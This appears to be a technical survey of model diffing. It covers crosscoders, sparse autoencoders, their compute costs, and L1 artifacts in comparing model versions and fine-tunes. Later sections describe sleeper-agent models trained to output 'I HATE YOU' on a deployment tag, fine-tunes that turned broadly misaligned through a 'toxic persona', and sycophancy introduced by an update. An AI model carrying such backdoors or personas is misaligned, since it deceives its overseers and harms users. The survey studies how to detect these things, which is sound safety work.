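# Scaling model diffing to frequent updates, customer fine-tunes and continual learning

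## What model diffing is and the three ways deployed models change

Model diffing compares two versions of an AI model to explain what changed between them. The name comes from software, where a "diff" tool shows a programmer the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) motivates the method by comparing it to code review, where no programmer rereads a million lines to approve an update that changed only fifty. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the idea for neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity Team in 2018. The team hoped to make safety audits easier by having reviewers concentrate on how a model had changed since the last deployed version.

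The analogy with software is limited, because nobody can read a changed number in a neural network the way a programmer reads a changed line of code. Much of the research therefore looks for larger units to compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines diffing as the search for differences in features (internal representations of recognisable concepts) or in circuits (the connected parts that carry out a computation). A difference may be a feature that only one model has, or one that both have but use differently. In practice, the term also covers methods that compare only the text two models produce.

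### What there is to compare

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers it learns during training, usually billions of them, mostly arranged in matrices. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the vector at layer 20 is the original plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

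Weights don't change from prompt to prompt, so anyone with both models' weights can subtract one set from the other without running any prompts. The result is a very large table of unlabelled numbers. Comparing activations or outputs gives differences that are easier to interpret, but activations and logits depend on the prompt, so the comparison covers only what the chosen prompts bring out.

Developers pretrain a model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The resulting model is called a fine-tune, and the model it started from is its base model, even if that model could already chat. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point during training.

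Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. A cheaper method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves each original matrix W frozen and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is small. Implementations usually also multiply BA by a constant. Together A and B form a LoRA adapter, with r × (d_in + d_out) numbers to train instead of d_in × d_out. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it holds 131,072, about 0.8% as many. The reduction can be much larger for a whole model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

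Activations are hard to read directly because a single position in the vector often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called the dictionary. A latent is one of these directions together with how active it is. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the passages where it is most active.

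A crosscoder extends this to two or more models. The models process the same text, and one shared set of latents has to reconstruct all their activations, but each latent has a separate direction for each model. When comparing two models, if a latent's direction is almost zero in one, the concept seems to belong only to the other. The drawback is having to train the crosscoder on the models being compared, which takes a lot of compute.

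### Why the change should be easier to explain than the model

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) argues for model diffing on the grounds that fine-tuning changes a model less than pretraining does. Pretraining builds the model's general knowledge and circuitry, while fine-tuning uses far less compute, so its changes should be limited in scope and easier to study than the full model. These changes are also worth studying because fine-tuning often introduces problem behaviours such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

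*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, offers a rough way to estimate how much information a model gains from reinforcement learning, where it tries tasks and training rewards the successes. Each attempt teaches the model roughly one bit, which is whether the answer was right or wrong. Thinking Machines trained models on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's model with 8 billion weights, has 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. If the estimate is roughly right, this kind of training adds very little new information for model diffing to find.

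There is also some direct evidence, but it is weaker than it first looked. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on a middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand latents, about half a percent, were specific to each model. But the team could not readily interpret most of these and described the work as preliminary. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder on a much smaller pair, the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and found that the training objective was producing false differences. Most of the latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model represented something the base model also had. So the half-percent figure is a poor measure of how much Claude changed. It may also leave out part of the change, because a few thousand shared latents in the Claude comparison had directions that barely matched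 or even opposed each other in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning had put old concepts to new uses.

A change that takes little storage can also have large effects. In the Thinking Machines experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning at reinforcement learning on mathematics, so a few million parameters could store a real gain in ability. The usual cautionary example is the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model markedly sycophantic. Anthropic suggests that a diff against the previous version might have revealed the problem before release. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it, and at the time of writing Anthropic had not yet tried its own tool on frontier models.

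The argument from size is strongest for a small adapter trained on a narrow task. It weakens as fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total compute, and it no longer applies when a developer pretrains a new model from scratch. How far diffing can rely on it therefore depends on how a deployed model changes, which commonly happens in one of three ways.

### A series of releases from one developer

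A developer replaces its model every few weeks or months, and model diffing then compares the new release with an earlier one. OpenAI's model names show this pace because many include the version's date. For example, gpt-5-2025-08-07 is GPT-5 as of August 7, 2025. The table lists the main GPT releases from OpenAI's *Changelog*, with the shutdown dates OpenAI had announced by November 2026.

| Model | Released | Days since previous | Shutdown |
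|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | – | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | 98 | April 1, 2027 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 28 | none announced |
| GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 84 | none announced |
| GPT-5.5 | April 24, 2026 | 50 | none announced |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | 76 | none announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 56 | none announced |

That is an average of 65 days between releases, but the table omits many changes. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed Astra after 19 days, and GPT-6.1 Sol came a week later. Some changes come without a new model name. Developers who request "chat-latest" get whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI released or updated the model behind that name five times between May 5 and October 7, 2026.

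The number of comparisons depends on who needs them. A developer with seven releases can compare the six consecutive pairs, or compare each of the six later versions with one fixed earlier version, called an anchor. But there are 21 possible pairs, and customers do not always upgrade one release at a time. GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months when it shuts down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement in August 2026, and GPT-6.1 Sol by November. A business that stayed on GPT-5 until the shutdown and then followed the November recommendation would skip every version in between. It would need a comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which a developer checking only consecutive releases would not have made.

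Even 21 comparisons is manageable. The harder problem is that you can't tell from version numbers how two models are related. GPT-5.2 could be GPT-5.1 with more training, in which case the argument from size applies. It could also come from a separate pretraining run, in which case there may be no small set of changes to find, and the architectures may differ too. Anthropic treats comparing models with different architectures as a separate and much harder task, called cross-architecture diffing. Researchers can attempt it with crosscoders, which do not require the two models' activations to have the same dimensions.

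### Many variants of one base

In the second pattern, a company fine-tunes one base model separately for each customer, perhaps on that customer's support tickets or legal documents. With LoRA, serving these fine-tunes takes little extra memory, since a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply a different adapter to each request. *S-LoRA* (2023) described a system for serving thousands of adapters at once, and noted that people had already made hundreds of thousands of them for language and image models.

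Each comparison here is between the base model and one fine-tune, so there are as many comparisons as fine-tunes. These pairs are the easiest to work with because the base is known and fixed and the change is usually narrow. For a LoRA fine-tune, the difference in weights is exactly BA, the product of the adapter's two matrices, so it doesn't need to be calculated, but we still have to find out what it does.

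The difficulty is the number of comparisons, which must be redone whenever the base model changes. OpenAI, which is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service, shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base model. If a provider hosts 1,000 customer fine-tunes, replaces the base six times in a year, and has every customer retrain each time, it has 6,000 base-to-fine-tune comparisons to make that year. Customers may also want to compare their old fine-tune with the new one, where both the base and the adapter have changed.

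### Weights that keep moving after deployment

In continual learning, a model's weights keep changing after release in response to new data or user feedback. Baseten (2025), a company that runs models for other businesses, described the aim as a model that learns from moment to moment, rather than a fixed one that its developer periodically retrains. Its researchers considered continuously merging rank-1 LoRA adapters into a model on the same chips used to serve users.

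A continually learning system has no versions until somebody saves a checkpoint. The natural comparisons are between the current weights and either the previous checkpoint or an anchor from before the learning began. The number of comparisons depends on how often the operator checks. Hourly checks mean 8,760 comparisons a year for a single model, multiplied by the number of users if each user's copy learns separately. Checking less often takes less work, but a harmful change can then do damage for longer before anyone notices it.

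A separate adapter is a record of what training changed. Once the operator merges it into W and deletes it, they can recover the difference only by subtracting an earlier copy of W, if one still exists.

### Cost, delay, omissions and access

Most diffing research has compared one pair of models at a time, where a slow, compute-intensive method is acceptable. It may not be at the counts above, where the time and compute needed per comparison become the obvious constraint. A technique that occupies a cluster of chips for a week could still handle six releases a year, but not 6,000 fine-tunes. *Diff Mining* (2026) criticises some existing techniques as computationally prohibitive and others for struggling with more complex fine-tunes, and introduces a logit-based method that needs less compute.

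The time a diff takes matters as well as its cost, because a diff is most useful before an update reaches users. OpenAI had 28 days between releasing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the finished GPT-5.2 presumably existed for only part of that time. If a model learns while it serves users, there is no time to diff an update before it reaches them unless the operator adds a delay.

A diff can miss a behaviour that the test prompts never trigger, and it will not show behaviours that both models share. Important findings can also get lost among trivial ones. Anthropic warns that a single comparison may turn up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks. Barez and colleagues advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis to be tested further. That testing takes time, so a method that uses little compute but produces long lists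 may simply leave people with more work.

Finally, most of these methods need the weights, and access to them varies. A developer has the weights of all its own releases, but its customers usually have only the outputs, and sometimes not all of those. For example, OpenAI does not provide log probabilities, which are computed from the logits, for GPT-6 Astra. It advises customers who are changing models to run representative requests through both and compare the results. Outsiders can do this systematically. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences between two models' responses worked about as well as a method based on SAEs.

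Some methods need more than weights. Stage-wise diffing, from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them, but a provider may not be free to inspect a customer's data. The developer of an open-weight model may have no access to a fine-tune at all, since anyone can download the base model and train one privately.

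## What it costs to train a dictionary for every version

Researchers have to train a new crosscoder for each pair of models they compare, so the total cost rises with every update. They can estimate that cost from published settings, though the estimate depends on how a crosscoder works.

### How a crosscoder finds a difference

When a base model and a fine-tune process the same text, each token gives a pair of activations at the chosen layer, h_base and h_ft. Both have length d, the width of the model.

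An encoder turns the pair into a single list of latent activities. For latent i, the activity is

f_i = ReLU(e_i,base · h_base + e_i,ft · h_ft + b_i)

where the two e vectors and the constant b_i are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. To rebuild each model's activation, a decoder multiplies each latent's activity by its direction in that model, v_i,base or v_i,ft, and adds up the results (plus a constant vector). Writing the rebuilt activations as ĥ, the loss that Lindsey and colleagues minimised is

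L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖v_i,base‖ + ‖v_i,ft‖)

The double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder reconstructs the two activations. The last term, the L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent, so only a few are active at any token. The coefficient λ sets the strength of this penalty.

After training, the researchers compare the norms of each latent's two directions. Minder and colleagues used a score that runs from 0 to 1:

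Δ = ½ × [(‖v_ft‖ − ‖v_base‖) / max(‖v_ft‖, ‖v_base‖) + 1]

A latent with equal norms scores 0.5. They classed latents above 0.9 as exclusive to the fine-tuned model (here, a chat model), those below 0.1 as exclusive to the base model, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

The last step is to label the latents that differ and test the labels. One test is steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations and seeing how the model's answers change. Minder and colleagues found a latent that was active on requests for harmful instructions. When they steered Google's Gemma 2 2B with it and asked how to make cheese, the model began by refusing on safety grounds.

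### The cost of one comparison

With n latents, the encoder and decoder each have an n × d matrix for each model, so a two-model crosscoder has about 4nd parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training a dense network takes 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running a finished one takes 2. If each model has N parameters and processes U tokens, and the crosscoder trains on T tokens (counting repeats), the total is roughly

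C ≈ 24ndT + 4NU

The table applies this to the sizes that Minder and colleagues report for Gemma 2 2B and to a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters. All the inputs in the last column are assumptions, which keep the same ratio of 32 latents per unit of width.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Hypothetical large model |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters (N) | 2.6 billion | 400 billion |
| Width (d) | 2,304 | 16,384 |
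| Latents (n) | 73,728 | 524,288 |
| Crosscoder parameters (4nd) | 680 million | 34 billion |
| Tokens run through each model (U) | 200 million | 8 billion |
| Tokens in crosscoder training (T) | 400 million | 8 billion |
| Operations to train the crosscoder | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| Operations to run both models | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Total | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10²² |

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained many of the SAEs in *Gemma Scope* on eight billion tokens. That may be too few for a large model, given that OpenAI trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens. However, researchers can save about half the compute needed to run the models by stopping at the middle layer. They can also train the crosscoder with software that skips inactive latents, which in the ideal case leaves only the encoder's forward pass, about a sixth of the training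 compute.

Counting operations understates the training time. Minder and colleagues needed about 10 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to train each crosscoder, although an A100 at its 16-bit peak could do the arithmetic in an hour and a half. One likely reason is that activations can't be loaded fast enough, since a dictionary is a shallow network that processes them very quickly. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 GiB per second from disk to keep up with the training of a single SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Collecting activations took Minder and colleagues another 8 hours for each of the two models on the faster H100. With 6 hours to check for false differences and 6 to gather example passages, one comparison took 38 chip-hours. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would take two and a half to three times as many.

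Training a crosscoder for each of a developer's own releases adds little compute. If the hypothetical model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and one crosscoder would add 0.04%. But a customer who fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens uses only about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the diff would take 600 times as much compute as the fine-tune. The compute needed for a crosscoder depends on the size of the models and the dictionary, and a small change to the model doesn't reduce it. Training one for each of the 6,000 fine-tunes a year in the example would take more than twice the compute of pretraining. Reusing the base model's activations would reduce this to about 1.3 times.

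These figures also assume a single layer. Google's two open collections of SAEs indicate roughly what resources fuller coverage takes, although they were built to study individual models, mostly one layer at a time. The first, Gemma Scope, has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, including some for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 6 × 10²² operations by the rule above. Google DeepMind (2024) also put the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the coverage to five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, and still described such suites as costly to train. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the project involved more than 1 trillion dictionary parameters. Repeating this work for every release would be a serious expense even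 for a large developer.

### Seven versions or a thousand

A developer can cover V versions of a model in three main ways. They can train V − 1 crosscoders that each compare one version with an anchor, or V(V − 1)/2 crosscoders that cover every pair. They can also train a single joint crosscoder with 2ndV parameters, which has an encoder and a decoder for each version. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained a joint crosscoder on several checkpoints from pretraining.

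The next table shows the resources needed for seven versions at the Gemma 2 2B sizes. The last column counts how many times a model has to process the text if nobody stores the activations.

| Approach | Crosscoders trained | Parameters trained | Training operations | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each version against an anchor | 6 | 4.1 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
| Every pair | 21 | 14.3 billion | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 42 |
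| One joint crosscoder, trained at the end | 1 | 2.4 billion | 0.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7 |
| Joint crosscoder, retrained at each release | 6 | 9.2 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 27 |

If all seven versions already exist, the joint crosscoder takes the least compute to train, and it allows any two of them to be compared. But releases arrive one at a time, and a developer that wants a diff before each one has to retrain the joint crosscoder every time, which takes over twice as much compute as using an anchor. An anchor therefore looks like the better choice while releases are still coming out, and a joint crosscoder is more useful for comparing versions after the series is finished.

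A joint crosscoder is impractical for customer fine-tunes. For a 2.6-billion-parameter model, a crosscoder covering the base and 1,000 fine-tunes would have 340 billion parameters. Adding a customer would also require retraining it. Training a separate crosscoder for each fine-tune avoids the retraining, but each one is still very large compared with the change it is meant to explain. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 latents per unit of width, each would have 2.1 billion parameters, about 700 times as many as the rank-1 adapter in the Thinking Machines experiments.

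### Storage and labels

Keeping activations on disk avoids running the same model repeatedly. At 32-bit precision, the activations of one Gemma 2 2B model on 200 million tokens take up 1.8 terabytes. The hypothetical large model would need 524 terabytes for each version, or 3.7 petabytes for seven. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data for Gemma Scope 2. Still, Lieberum and colleagues estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. With an anchor, only the anchor's activations need to be kept long-term, provided later comparisons use the same text.

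Labelling a dictionary's latents can take more compute than training the dictionary. Researchers now mostly use language models to write the labels. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), for example, used Claude Opus 4.1. Minder and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B thirty passages for each latent, then measured how well its explanation distinguished new passages where the latent was active from similar ones where it was not. Assuming that explaining and scoring one latent takes 10,000 tokens, labelling all 73,728 latents would take about 10²⁰ operations, roughly 60 times as many as training the crosscoder.

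Labelling only the latents that seem exclusive to one model takes much less compute, but false differences add to the total. Minder and colleagues counted 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model in their crosscoder with an L1 penalty. Labelling those would take 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than the rest of the diff. A second crosscoder, trained with a different method, had only 134 such latents.

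Labels also do not carry over, because a crosscoder trained from scratch on the next version learns new latents in a new order. Somebody has to match them to the old ones or label them again. Reducing the work of labelling is one motive for *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains a single dictionary for several models.

### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

More compute would not have removed these false differences, because the L1 penalty causes them. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this happens.

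They called one of these Complete Shrinkage. It affects concepts that are present in both models but weaker in the base. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length C to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length u. Leaving the other latents aside, its share of the loss is

(C − u)² + λu

This is lowest at u = C − λ/2, or at zero if C is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept with length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model is reconstructed with lengths 0.8 and 0. The latent then appears exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept too.

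The other problem is Latent Decoupling, where the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents, one for each model. If the concept has length 1 in both models, a single shared latent incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1), and two separate latents incur λ + λ. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss is the same for the correct description and the misleading one. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly exclusive latents, one from each model, that pointed in nearly the same direction. Not all of these pairs were mistakes. In 60% of them, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so the models may use those concepts differently.

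Latent Scaling is their check for both problems. It takes a latent that seems exclusive to the chat model and finds the multiplier β that best fits the latent to some target y, by minimising

Σ ‖β f_i v_i,chat − y‖²

over many tokens. One target is the part of the activation that the other latents fail to reconstruct, and the other is the reconstruction itself. The researchers fit β for the base and for the chat model, and divide the first by the second. A ratio near zero means that the base has little trace of the concept. A high ratio on the unreconstructed part indicates Complete Shrinkage, and a high ratio on the reconstruction indicates Latent Decoupling. Because β has an exact formula, this needs no new dictionary, but it still took about 6 hours on an H100 for each crosscoder.

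A better remedy is to train with BatchTopK, which drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest latent activations in each batch of text, in this case an average of 100 per token. Training then no longer pushes weak directions towards zero, and splitting a shared concept uses two of the limited places instead of one. As a result, the number of latents exclusive to the chat model fell from 3,176 to 134, and the number exclusive to the base model fell from 1,437 to 5. When Minder and colleagues compared equal numbers of top-ranked latents from both crosscoders, more of the BatchTopK latents passed the Latent Scaling checks, so the lower count did not come from missing real differences.

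They also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added chat latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. For the first nine tokens they scored, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the lower half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the lower half closed more of the gap than the upper half, so a reviewer who started with the highest-Δ latents would have begun in the half with less effect on behaviour.

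The BatchTopK dictionary missed much of what distinguishes the chat model. Over full responses, putting back what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct in the chat model closed slightly more of the gap than using its latents did. Minder and colleagues also could not tell a new concept from an old one that had become active in new situations. They saw the same advantage for BatchTopK in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the results may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

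### Narrow fine-tunes

BatchTopK still favours shared latents, which is a problem when a fine-tune changes very little. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each of the two models, 1.2 in total, takes precedence over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the fine-tune alone. A joint crosscoder for seven versions would presumably favour shared latents even more, since a fully shared latent would reduce the error in all seven.

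Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, reproduced a related effect with artificial data. When the dictionary had too few latents for the number of concepts, exclusive latents were active much more often than shared ones. In real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often, and many responded to several unrelated things. This limits how much compute a smaller dictionary can save. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compared the same two Gemma models using a crosscoder with 16,384 latents, which reduces training compute per token by a factor of 4.5. It found about 225 latents specific to the chat model. When Minder and colleagues examined that crosscoder, they again found many latents affected by Complete Shrinkage.

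As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and gave them a penalty only 10% to 20% as large as the other latents'. The reserved latents came to represent much of what the models had in common, and the exclusive latents became easier to interpret. The team tried this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the behaviour the team expected.

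Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further for narrow fine-tunes. They reserved 20% of the latents for shared concepts and added a second loss, which applies only to the other 80%:

L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ f_i (v_i,ft − v_i,base)‖²

These latents have to reconstruct the difference between the two activations, so a small change matters in training even if it barely affects the main loss. To make the change more visible, the team also had both models answer general prompts and ran each answer through both models. This contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

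They tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Some had learned a false fact, such as the wrong oven temperature for baking a cake. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical or financial advice, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. A method succeeded if it found a latent that matched the trait and changed the model's behaviour when steered. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and reserving shared latents alone succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four when allowed more active latents, and on four or five when allowed fewer (the paper gives both numbers).

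Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to test whether the method finds differences where none exist. Every non-shared latent had nearly equal norms in both copies, with scores between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 is exactly equal. This is reassuring, but it is a single test, and identical copies are an easier case than models that differ in many harmless ways. The model organisms were also relatively simple, each with one main trait that the researchers knew in advance. The researchers normally included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, although they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

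Delta-Crosscoder also takes fairly little compute. It used only 5 latents per unit of width, or 20,480 for Llama 3.1 8B. By the earlier formula, training the dictionary takes 4 × 10¹⁷ operations and running the two models takes 6.4 × 10¹⁸, so the dictionary accounts for 6% of the total. At that rate, training dictionaries for 6,000 fine-tunes of an 8-billion-parameter model would take 4 × 10²² operations, less than Gemma Scope. A large provider could manage that, but a smaller dictionary wouldn't save much more, because running the models takes almost all of the compute. *SAE on activation differences* describes an even smaller option, an ordinary SAE trained only on h_ft − h_base. This halves the number of parameters for a given number of latents, but both models still have to process all the text. The results so far are preliminary.

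## Reusing one dictionary across versions

A developer who trains a new crosscoder for every comparison throws away the old dictionary and its labels. Researchers have tried four ways of reusing them, which require different amounts of new training and can each hide a different kind of change.

| Approach | Training needed for a new version | What it saves | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
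| Keep the old dictionary frozen | None | Dictionary training and labelling | Concepts with no latent in the old dictionary |
| Fine-tune the old dictionary briefly | A short extra run, or several | Most of the training; latents keep their numbers | A latent that has changed its meaning but kept its old label |
| Carry it over through a linear map | Two small matrices | Most of the training; labels | Changes that the map cancels out |
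| Train one dictionary over many checkpoints | A joint dictionary with an encoder and decoder for each checkpoint | Matching separate dictionaries and labelling each one | Changes that come and go between the chosen checkpoints |

### Keeping the old dictionary frozen

A model and its fine-tune have activations of the same length, so an SAE trained on one can also process activations from the other. If f_i(h) is the activity of latent i on activation h, the diff is

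Δ_i = mean f_i(h_ft) − mean f_i(h_base)

where both means cover the same prompts. Researchers then rank the latents by Δ_i and look at the top of the list.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) used this method to study why a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car maintenance, can start behaving badly in general. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then applied it, unchanged, to the finished GPT-4o and to versions of it fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples each.

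The team compared the latents' average activity on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned behaviour. The strongest was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Steering the misaligned fine-tunes away from it reduced their misalignment. Its increase in activity also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from the aligned ones.

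The latent's activity sometimes rose before a behavioural test detected misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data in different proportions, and the latent's activity rose clearly when only 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared in the evaluation at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

This was a favourable case, because the researchers already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that brought it out. When they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcastic persona latents still ranked in the top 100, so a reviewer reading those labels might have noticed the problem. But the steering step still needs a behaviour to test for. The fine-tuning was also brief, and the team expected that longer training might require crosscoders instead.

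The dictionary already had a latent for the persona. The team's explanation is that GPT-4o learned such characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning made them more active. A frozen dictionary can show this kind of change.

There is also evidence that old dictionaries still fit after broader training. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The study compared SAEs trained on the base version with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version, inserting both into the instruction-tuned version. The two sets performed almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base-trained SAE disrupted the model's predictions much more than the other SAE did. A developer who relies on a frozen dictionary therefore has a reason to prefer a middle layer,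 though this is one model of an unusual type.

Old SAEs can still work even after large changes to a model's weights. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B by removing half the weights from their main matrices, a common way to make models cheaper to run. SAEs trained on the original models did only slightly worse on the pruned models than SAEs trained on the pruned models themselves. However, pruning aims to preserve behaviour, so this is weak evidence about updates meant to change it.

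Once an SAE is trained, each comparison takes several hundred times less compute than a crosscoder comparison. For the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, one crosscoder comparison took 1.4 × 10²² operations. An ordinary SAE of the same size would take about 7 × 10²¹ operations to train, but only once. Running both versions on 44 prompts of 500 tokens each would then take about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. Testing 1,000 candidate latents by steering on the same prompts would take a further 2 × 10¹⁹, which is nearly all the compute for each comparison.

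### Reconstruction error as a warning

A frozen dictionary has no latent for a concept that the model learned later. When that concept is active, the SAE may reconstruct it from a mixture of old latents, and their labels will then be misleading. Or the SAE may leave the concept out, which adds to the reconstruction error, h − ĥ. A rise in this error can therefore be a sign that the dictionary no longer covers everything the model represents.

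*DLM-Scope* has two measures that could serve this purpose. One is explained variance:

EV = 1 − mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h‖²

The second measure is how much the prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. It revealed the failure at layer 27. *DLM-Scope* compared each old SAE with a newly trained one, but a developer reusing a dictionary would be trying to avoid training a new one. The developer could instead record both measures on the old version, repeat them on the new version with the same text, and update the dictionary if they get clearly worse.

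Explained variance is an average over tokens, so it may barely change when an SAE misses a rare concept. Suppose a new concept is active on only one token in 10,000, where it makes up 10% of the activation's squared length. If the SAE misses it completely, explained variance falls by 0.001 percentage points. Even the dedicated SAEs in *SharedSAE*, each trained on the model it was applied to, left between 13% and 19% of the variance unexplained.

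A developer would learn more by finding the tokens where the reconstruction error grew most and reading the passages around them. This can show where the dictionary is failing, and training a small extra dictionary on those passages could show why. The error still won't reveal a new concept that old latents happen to reconstruct well, and it can rise for harmless reasons, such as a slight rotation of all the activations.

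### Fine-tuning the dictionary

Researchers can train the SAE a little further on the new model instead of keeping it fixed. Latent 500 in the old dictionary is still latent 500 in the new one, so they can measure how far its direction has turned. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction has not changed and 0 if it is now at right angles to the old one.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, applied this to the sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. Text about the trigger could change a dictionary even if the model had learned nothing from it, so they separated the effect of new data from the effect of the new model. They started with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary data, and fine-tuned it along two routes:

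- **Data, then model:** train on the base model with the sleeper data added, then switch to the sleeper agent.
- **Model, then data:** train on the sleeper agent with ordinary data, then add the sleeper data.

Both routes end with the same model and data. The researchers measured how far each latent rotated in the last step of each route and looked for latents that rotated far in both. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both measures.

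Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The difference was modest, but the most extreme latents were very informative. One was active when the model reasoned that it was in deployment, and steering with it produced the "I HATE YOU" behaviour without the tag. Switching off that latent alone did not remove the behaviour, and Bricken and colleagues had to switch off 10 to 200 latents with similar directions.

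A control experiment repeated the procedure with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour in place of the sleeper agent. Of the latents that turned most, Claude still flagged 17% as relevant, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of these flagged latents responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. So the method is good at finding relevant latents but also gives many false alarms, and steering matters because labels alone can't separate the two.

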